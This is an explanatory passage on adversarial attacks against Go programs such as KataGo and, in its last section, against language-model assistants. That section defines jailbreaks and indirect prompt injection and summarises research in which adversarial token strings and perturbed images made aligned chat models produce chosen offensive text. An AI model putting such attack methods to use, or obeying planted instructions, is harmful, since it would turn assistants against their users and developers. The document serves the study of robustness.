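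A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores one point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection that only its stones surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, 6.5 points in the games described here. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs can't negotiate, so they need an automatic scoring rule.

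KataGo's neural network reads the position, the latest moves and the rules in force. Its policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and its value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then explores possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one future position to a tree at each visit. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

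V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions already searched after move c, and P(c) is the probability that the policy output gave that move. N is the number of positions searched so far below the current one, n(c) is the number searched after move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, while the second favours moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. After the last visit, KataGo usually plays the move it has searched most.

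The network can therefore steer the search away from a good move. Suppose α is 1, and the network gives a bad move a probability of 90% and a value of 0.95, while the only good move gets a probability of 0.1% and an initial value of 0.80. By the formula, the search first tries the good move after about 24,000 visits. With unlimited visits, the search would examine every continuation and never make a mistake, but no computer can do that for Go.

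KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy output to match the moves the search ranked highest, and the value output to predict the winner. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better training data.

### Why KataGo was a hard target

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually difficult to exploit. They estimated that its network without search plays at about the level of Europe's top 100, and that KataGo surpasses every person when it uses more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its Elo rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-rated person at the time. They based these estimates on a chain of results between programs, linked to human play through ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four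 professionals from the world's top 30.

KataGo had also played more than 56 million training games against an opponent that was trying to win, which should have removed any weakness easy to find. And it looks ahead, which is why Gleave had told Filan in December 2020 that attacking such a program was "going to become much harder".

An early result suggested that the attack might work anyway. Michael Dennis, who had also worked on the robot experiments, built a board position that a person can win by answering each threat with an obvious move. When KataGo played both sides, the side that should have won lost 40% of the time. But the position looks nothing like those in real games, and an attacker who can only place stones and pass has to lead KataGo into trouble from an empty board.

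### Training an adversary against a frozen program

As in the robot experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen victim, but this time with gray-box access to the victim's network. The adversary's network was much smaller than the victim's and started from random weights. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The main change was to the adversary's search. An ordinary Go program models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does, so it avoids traps that a good reply would defeat. The adversary's search instead predicts KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy output. Suppose a trap leaves the adversary with a 5% chance of winning if KataGo finds the right reply and 95% if it doesn't. An ordinary search would value the trap at about 5%. If KataGo's policy gives the right reply a probability of only 2%, the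 adversary's search values the trap at 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

This prediction is accurate for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search whenever it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of KataGo's visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster, less exact version.

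An untrained adversary almost always loses, so the researchers also trained its network to predict other things, such as who would own each point at the end, so that it could learn even from lost games. They also trained it against increasingly strong victims. For the more powerful of their two adversaries, they started with an early, weak KataGo network without search and switched to a later network whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. After the latest network, they gave KataGo more search, in stages up to 131,072 visits, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

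Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beat KataGo while losing to players whom KataGo beats, and they counted the computing time it took. A better Go player than KataGo would also have won, but they would have hesitated to call training one an attack.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and left a few hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's area. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

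The automatic scoring rule, a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, removes only stones that can't survive even if their opponent stops defending. The scattered stones could survive in that case, so they stayed on the board. Empty points that touch both colours count for neither side, so KataGo got nothing for most of its area, while the adversary kept its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted an average win of 134.5 points, though it was one move away from losing by about 86.

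Some Go players objected that this was a trick of computer scoring, and two people at a board would have agreed that KataGo had won. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, arguing that players normally capture dead stones before counting this way and that the adversary still loses by "realistic judgments".

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost the game it was set up to play. KataGo was trained on many rule sets, and this one was at least as common as any other. The network also receives the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make KataGo pass as people do. The attack therefore fits the definition of an adversarial input, because KataGo's output was wrong for its task. But the attack also depended on KataGo searching very little. Even when the attacker used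 the more exact search, its win rate fell to 88% when KataGo used 8 visits and to 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

The researchers then patched KataGo to remove the disputed tactic, so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside territory certain to remain its own. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used search. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

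Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. Gleave recalled that the team doubted the method would work again and considered cancelling the run, but let it continue because some of their processors were idle. A few days later the adversary began to win.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop, so Wang and colleagues call it the cyclic adversary. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches.

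| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | Original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

The results against the original program matter because they show that the cyclic adversary doesn't depend on a flaw the patch introduced. The patched program can't pass in some positions where passing is the right move, and another adversary learned to exploit this. The win rates in the last two rows are less precise than the others. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

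Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or about 2,200 days on one V100 GPU. Earlier accounts give lower win rates because the researchers continued training the adversary after those accounts were written. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

A Go expert on the team analyzed one game in detail. The adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. A good player would consider the group dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 on, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience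 might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, and therefore the game.

In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually, so a network can learn to judge these positions better than KataGo does.

The misjudgement depends on the loop. Wang and colleagues broke the loop in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves, the number of liberties and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. Wu reported similar tests in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack. KataGo judged positions correctly when the surrounding stones did not form a loop, even if they still enclosed a group.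 Wu's explanation is that the convolutional network passes liberty counts from stone to stone and counts the same liberties repeatedly around a loop.

Wu also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. This would explain how the flaw survived millions of games of self-play, since KataGo's opponents were copies of itself and had no reason to aim for such positions. Similarly, the robots had never trained against opponents that lay down on purpose.

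Unusual play alone was not enough to beat KataGo. The researchers also tried simple fixed strategies, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. Helped by White's bonus points, the edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the original program without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits.

### How far looking ahead helps

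Gleave's prediction was partly right. A small amount of search defeated the passing adversary, and search made the cyclic adversary take much more compute to train. More visits also reduced the cyclic adversary's win rate, as the table shows. But KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, nearly 17,000 times as many as the adversary used. Each move at that setting takes more than an hour on expensive consumer hardware.

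Search fails here because it relies on the faulty network. When the search stops before the capture, it uses the network's value output for the last position reached, which wrongly treats the ring as safe. More visits help if they let the search reach the capture. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of them.

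The adversary can respond to more search by setting its traps further ahead. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent a capture and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in games from an earlier stage of training, against a victim with less search, and 8.4 in games that the final adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits. They also took five positions from games KataGo lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

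KataGo's losses remove most of the remaining support for the claim that the weakness is specific to perception. The robot experiments had not ruled out that a system that plans ahead would be safe, but KataGo does plan ahead, and it has complete and accurate information about the board. Someone defending the claim can still blame KataGo's convolutional network, but they would then be making a claim about the network's architecture rather than about perception.

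### A winner that beginners can beat

Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times, according to FAR AI's *Human games*, a page of game records from the research organisation behind much of the project. The public also played the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games, because its search predicted human opponents' moves as if KataGo were playing.

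The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call such relations non-transitive, and the robot games showed the same pattern. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that among experts the stronger player reliably wins.

Giving each player a single rating cannot describe this triangle. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over KataGo. Since KataGo at 4,096 visits should rate above 4,500, the adversary would rate above 5,100, far higher than any person, yet it plays at a novice's level. The estimates of KataGo's strength also assume transitivity, because they combine results between different programs. Their exact values are therefore doubtful, but even with an error of hundreds of points, KataGo at 4,096 visits would still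 be stronger than the best human players.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine would build a small group inside KataGo's area, let KataGo surround it, then loosely surround KataGo's surrounding stones and capture them before KataGo defended. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. In the game Pelrine lost, the capture succeeded, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

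The adversary needed 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a far larger share than the robot attacks required, and nobody had exploited the flaw in three years of public use. But the search had to succeed only once, because it produced a strategy that people could understand and use in new games. Others have since used it against several programs. This partly answers the objection that a search on this scale can find some weakness in any system.

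### Other Go programs

The cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. Both used enough search to be superhuman. The adversary's search still modeled them as KataGo, so it often mispredicted their moves. In the discussion of the online essay, one of the researchers argued that even 3.5% is a high win rate, because a person who won that often against the top-ranked human player would be among the world's top 250.

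Pelrine's games are better evidence that the programs share the flaw. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged the rings badly. The adversary's low win rates against other programs therefore reflect how closely its play was fitted to KataGo more than how robust those programs are. Attacks on speech recognisers also transferred poorly when they had to produce one exact sentence, but in Go the general strategy transferred even though the trained adversary mostly did not.

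*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022), from the same year, describes a different attack that also combines search with a frozen victim's own network. Timbers and colleagues tested it on a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits is uncertain, and Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, depending on the comparison used. Their own attack worked on a program well above that range.

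It is also unclear whether the two teams found the same flaw. Gleave thought they had not, because a final board in an early version of the other paper didn't look like the capture of a ring. The AlphaZero result supports the claim that such programs are exploitable, but without full records of those games, it doesn't show whether they have many different weaknesses.

Lan and colleagues stayed closer to the original experiments on images. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one side had already secured. A change counted only if a stronger player, KataGo with 800 visits, estimated that it altered the chance of winning by no more than 0.1. An attack on KataGo's choice of move succeeded if KataGo chose a good move before the change but afterwards chose one that cut its chance of winning by at least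 0.5.

In 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, adding one or two stones made KataGo blunder this way in every game when it didn't search, and in 68% of games when it used 50 visits. An attack on KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning succeeded in 58% of games at 50 visits. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of killing a much larger white group.

Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 altered positions from all the experiments. After a short look, they agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised all the blunders that networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because these were subtler.

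Wang and colleagues objected that the altered positions were unrealistic. The network's input includes the latest moves as well as the stones, so the added stones made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could just make it resign. Lan and colleagues' findings give the objection some support, because they concluded that the attack often worked by exploiting the network's reliance on the last move. Also, 50 visits is below the 128 at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo clearly superhuman. The experiment shows that a small change to a board can mislead a program that searches, but it is weaker evidence about programs at full strength.

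Lan and colleagues also compared the networks of four Go programs without search. Stronger programs were more resistant to attacks on their choice of move, and KataGo was the most resistant. But resistance to attacks on the estimated chance of winning didn't follow playing strength, and KataGo ranked third. The immaturity version predicts that stronger programs are more robust to both kinds of attack.

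### Whether KataGo should be called superhuman

According to the online essay's title, no Go program is superhuman, because strong amateurs can beat the best ones. *Scientific American* similarly asked *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in a headline that also said flaws in a top program "cast doubt" on the idea.

One reader of the essay objected that people had only carried out a strategy that a computer had used a great deal of computation to find. The essay's author answered that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a player who beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a memorised computer refutation of an opening would still have won the game. The reader replied that after millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen, it would be doubtful who had really won. The author's argument is stronger for Pelrine's games, because Pelrine had no fixed sequence to repeat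 and had to apply a general idea to each new position.

KataGo is almost certainly stronger than people in ordinary play. In *go lives*, Lantz discusses a match in which the top player Shin Jinseo took a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, but Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed, still called KataGo "100% superhuman". Three games are too few to measure the gap, but the best players do not usually take a handicap against an equal opponent.

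FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) still uses the word "superhuman", but only to mean that a program surpasses top professionals in general, so it can still fail where an amateur would not. This is more useful than denying that KataGo is superhuman, because it separates average-case from worst-case performance. Denying it also hides how unusual KataGo's failure is, since no person who plays at its level would lose repeatedly to the same elementary trap.

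If "better than people" in the immaturity version refers to results in ordinary play, KataGo is a counterexample. Replying that a program with such a weakness was never really better than people would make the claim unfalsifiable, because finding an exploitable weakness in any system would be enough to exclude that system. A better argument is that the threshold is higher and a still stronger program would be safe. The fall in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% gives this argument some support, though KataGo needed about 2,400 times as many visits to achieve it.

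## Attempts to repair the Go programs, and what they say about the cause

A version of the vision claim could survive KataGo's defeats if convolution causes the failure, because the Go programs may then have the same defect as image classifiers. The programs that lost to the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of the program's stones, probably all process the board with convolutional networks, as image classifiers long have. KataGo's network also receives the board as a grid, much as an image classifier receives a picture, but with 22 features for each point instead of three colour values for each pixel. Researchers have tested whether convolution is the cause by replacing the network, and attempts to train the flaw away provide further evidence.

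### A miscount around the ring

A convolutional layer in KataGo computes each point's new values from the old values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves about one point per layer. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu argued from this that KataGo counts liberties repeatedly around a loop. In Wu's account, the network adds each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the total to the other. If a count of three arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, a count of four continues to the west.

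This works for groups that form a line or branch like a tree. But suppose 12 stones form a ring and each has one liberty of its own. A count that travels once around the ring correctly reaches 12, but nothing stops it there, and after a second lap it reaches 24. The network would then evaluate an endangered ring as safe. To avoid this, it would need to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu compared the error to a common programming mistake, in which a search that keeps no record of where it has been works on trees but fails on loops.

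Wu's hypothesis also depends on large endangered rings being rare. A correct method for handling them would use more of the network's capacity for little benefit, so training is unlikely to produce it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they occur constantly and a few layers can span them. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason for the flaw, but had no view on whether a different kind of network would do better.

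KataGo's design complicates the part about convolution. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu explained that AlphaZero's original network processed the board purely locally. One of Wu's first improvements was a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within a single layer. KataGo still misjudged rings, so whole-board information was clearly not enough to prevent the miscount. The miscount could still occur because a summary of the whole board doesn't necessarily record which liberties have already been counted.

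Wu knew about the misjudgement before anyone had turned it into a reliable way to win. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dated the tests of Leela Zero and other programs on ring positions to about 2020 or 2021. Nobody knew then that an opponent could force such positions from an empty board.

### Training KataGo on rings

From December 2022, about 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from hand-written positions that contained rings and were based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

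*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other repairs. The team included several of the researchers behind the original attack and used the same method. They wanted a program that avoids blunders an ordinary player could easily correct, and that nobody can reliably beat with little computation.

The original adversary never won against the KataGo network of December 2023. Further training against that network brought its win rate back up to 92%. The 92% figure must come from a fairly low search setting, because the win rate was 65% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when it used 65,536. The adversary still won by capturing a ring of stones.

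Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the retrained adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary. It built a larger, oblong ring and won most of its games. The table shows how adversaries trained against three successive KataGo networks performed. The last column gives the total computation used to train each adversary, including the computation used for the earlier adversary it started from.

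| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

Each row involves a different adversary, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo became more vulnerable. The adversary that built oblong rings also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, whereas the one trained specifically for that network won 27% after about four times as much additional training. The December network was therefore more exploitable than the 27% win rate indicated.

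Training on rings made some attacks harder. The adversary trained against the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues took as a sign that fewer variants still worked. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the original KataGo by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this attack against the December network at 512 visits. But with the oblong ring, Pelrine won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

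A person could easily have defended in all these games. The adversary's group inside the ring had few liberties and no way to escape, so KataGo only had to capture it before losing the ring.

### The gift attack

One adversary exploited a weakness that does not involve rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues began its training from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. After training with 6% as much computation as KataGo, it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

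The attack depends on superko, a rule that prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier position. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

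Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when the superko rule changed. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where they are usually harmless because the moves were played in a different order. Wu's best guess was that the network had learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

Miscounting liberties around a loop can't explain this failure, but the other half of Wu's hypothesis fits it well. In both cases, the network seems to have learned a rule that works in almost all of its training games, and the adversary steers the game towards a position where the rule fails.

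The gift attack is less robust than the ring attack. The danger is only two or three moves away, so KataGo usually finds it when it searches more, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. The attack also works only if KataGo rates the gift highly and doesn't search far enough to find the result. Pelrine reproduced it when KataGo used a single visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost every one of more than 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

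### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers devoted only a small part of its training to rings because they also wanted it to keep improving at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more weight in a second repair, which started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. They trained the victim with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this nine times.

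At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. Each also kept beating the earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from every previous round.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a convolutional network that learns to guard against rings in one corner, then forgets this while learning about the next corner, and so goes around the board forever. The victims failed to generalise, rather than forgetting what they had learned. The adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Although a person would recognise all these variations as the same trick, a small change was often enough to beat a victim that had just learned to handle the previous version.

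The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two programs shared weaknesses even though they had learned to resist rings by training on different examples.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the final victim, to imitate an attacker who had seen none of the intermediate ones. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary but learned a different attack, on a ring of the victim's stones. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the ring at a weak link. The victim could capture some of those stones, but instead it repairs the link, fills its own last liberty and loses the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of its games against the victim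 at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim.

When the victim used 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games, and more training did not help. A second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. These results suggest that the repair helps protect a program that searches deeply, though other attacks, such as the ninth adversary's, still work there. A plateau is also a poor guide to what further training would achieve. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by a single graphics chip) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

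The new adversaries used 600 visits against a victim with 512, but the extra search does not fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the two new adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

The defence training only slightly weakened the program's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the final victim was 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, which still left it far stronger than any person. All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against any one known attack therefore takes much less computation than finding it. The attacker still has an advantage because the victim's network stays fixed during the search for the next attack.

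### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair tested the convolution hypothesis directly. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a network that divides its input into patches, here two points by two, and can combine information from any of them in every layer. *Beyond the Board*, the team's account of the work for general readers, says they hoped the change would help with patterns too large for a convolutional network to process locally.

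The transformer learned from scratch by self-play. Earlier transformer Go programs had learned from games played by people and convolutional programs, so they could have inherited the convolutional programs' misjudgements. The new program's estimated rating at 65,536 visits was 3,974, above the highest human rating on record, 3,877. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training, even though an amateur can beat that adversary. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total training took more than four times as much computation as the transformer's, which was a lot compared with the other attacks. But most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the additional training took less computation than the transformer's training. Pelrine also beat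 the transformer by hand, and found it the easiest of the repaired programs to attack with a ring.

In this experiment, the adversary still captured rings, though it built them in more crowded positions. It also beat a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so it was not relying on a peculiarity of transformers. When the team had considered the experiment in a discussion of FAR AI's 2023 article, one commenter had predicted that the attack would look completely different and doubted that the experiment would settle the question. Another commenter, who had suspected that convolution was the cause, wrote under *Beyond the Board* after the results appeared that it "looks like I was wrong".

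Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, but it may make the flaw worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Tseng and colleagues report that this mixed network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, where rings are shorter. This is evidence against the idea that it was vulnerable because its 16 layers were too few to trace a large ring. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, which fell to 1.7% when a single stone was swapped to break the ring. They concluded that a slightly deeper transformer would probably have the same flaw,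 but did not rule out that a much deeper one, or some other design, could avoid it.

The broken ring also shows that a rival explanation is incomplete. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suspected that the attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead for the program to foresee. The delay is part of how the attacks defeat search, but it can't alone explain why the same board looks lost with a ring and won without one.

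A defect shared by convolutional networks and transformers is hardly specific to vision, even though vision transformers are image models too. Transformers were first developed for text, and the same basic design underlies today's language models.

The experiment also counts against the claim that the weakness is a sign of immaturity. The transformer and the convolutional network it was compared with both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger during training. Something similar may happen with people. Tseng and colleagues noted that some beginners rush to capture dead stones, which wastes moves but also removes the stones an adversary would use later. Better players leave such stones alone. Nobody has shown that the networks became vulnerable for this reason, and the strongest of them was only about as good as the best people, so the trend may not continue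 far above human level.

### Self-play and its alternatives

All these programs learned by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause. The transformer's one loss to a professional fits this explanation. It came after the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. KataGo's developers fixed the problem by adding positions from the sequence to its training, but the transformer's training did not include them. Two different kinds of network apparently developed a similar weakness because self-play rarely led them into those positions.

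This evidence comes from only one game. The transformer experiment changed the network but kept the training method, so it could not show whether the weakness comes from self-play or from deep learning in general. To find out, someone would have to train a strong neural Go program by another method and attack it just as hard.

Tseng and colleagues suggest several alternatives. One is to train against a population of different opponents, as PSRO does. Another is to aim for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimisation does this by repeatedly adjusting a strategy towards the actions that would have done better, and a program based on it beat professional poker players. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. These methods can therefore produce strong players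 in very large games, but KataGo was also strong against people and still was not robust.

Evidence from other games is mixed. In the Laser Tag and Street Fighter II experiments, training with populations delayed attacks, and league training barely reduced them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* had better results in a small coin-collecting game, where two of its training methods produced agents that still scored well under both of the paper's main attacks. Small games have far fewer situations to cover than Go, so these results may not carry over.

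Another approach, which Tseng and colleagues only propose, is to let the victim program keep learning during an attack instead of keeping it fixed. The program could then adapt before the attacker had perfected a strategy, which would remove the advantage that made it possible to train adversarial policies. Continued learning would also bring back the risk of new faults after testing.

### KataGo in 2026

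Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings differ in size, the number of liberties, the eyes they contain and the other groups fighting nearby, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of most of the combinations.

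This gives a reason to doubt one of the more hopeful conclusions from the 2024 experiments. Tseng and colleagues suggested that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against a known attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks had used most of the computation, so they proposed developing faster ways to search for them. Whether this could work depends on how much training on one example helps the network with others. If the network learns little beyond the particular ring, as the nine rounds suggest, the collection would have to be impractically large.

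KataGo has since moved away from purely convolutional networks. According to its training log, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to them on 25 August. They are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, according to the log, and the top-rated network appears to be one of them. The log has no information on how they handle rings, and the 2024 attacks targeted older networks. The earlier transformer's defeats are a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the flaw. But that transformer was much weaker and was trained without hand-picked positions, so its 78% loss rate is not a reliable estimate for KataGo today.

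## Language models since 2022

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Language model assistants are a further test of the claims that only image models, or only perception systems, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Their main input is text, which comes in discrete pieces, and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. If either claim were true, a text assistant that reasons should be robust.

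Adversarial inputs can change an assistant's behavior as well as a classifier's labels. In a jailbreak, a user gets the assistant to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the assistant reads while working for someone else, and the assistant follows them.

### Text and image inputs

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared attacks through text with attacks through images. In both cases the adversary had white-box access and tried to make a model's reply include a chosen offensive word or phrase.

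In the text attacks, the adversary could add up to 30 tokens to a user's message in an otherwise harmless conversation. The stronger of two published methods succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, 61% against a chat version of LLaMA without safety training, and 8% against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training. But when the added tokens came before the user's question instead of after it, the rates were 2% for the LLaMA chat version and 6% for Vicuna, so a low rate did not prove that safety training worked.

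The image attacks targeted Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, three open systems that accept pictures. An image encoder in each system converts the picture into vectors, lists of numbers like those the language model uses internally to represent words. Pixels vary almost continuously, so the researchers could follow the gradient from the model's reply back to the picture, as in the first attacks on image classifiers. They started from pictures of random noise, and small changes were enough for the attack to succeed every time on all three systems, including two versions of Mini GPT-4.

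This result favours a weak form of the claim about machine vision, namely that image inputs are easier to attack than text. Mini GPT-4 is the clearest case because it contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Vicuna had resisted the text attacks, but it produced offensive text when the attack came through an image. The comparison was uneven, though, because the adversary could change every pixel by any amount but could change only 30 tokens.

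Mini GPT-4 is also evidence against the strict claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision. The picture only supplied vectors, which the language model, Vicuna, turned into offensive text. This shows that an attacker could trigger harmful responses from Vicuna, but not that text alone could trigger them.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether the text attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. They used brute force to find token strings that made GPT-2 produce a particular, very unlikely continuation, then tested whether the two attack methods could find any string that did the same. Every test had a solution, but the methods found one in only 11.1% and 3.1% of cases. With ten times as many tokens, they found one in only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that it was robust, and the researchers conjectured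 that a better search would succeed with text alone.

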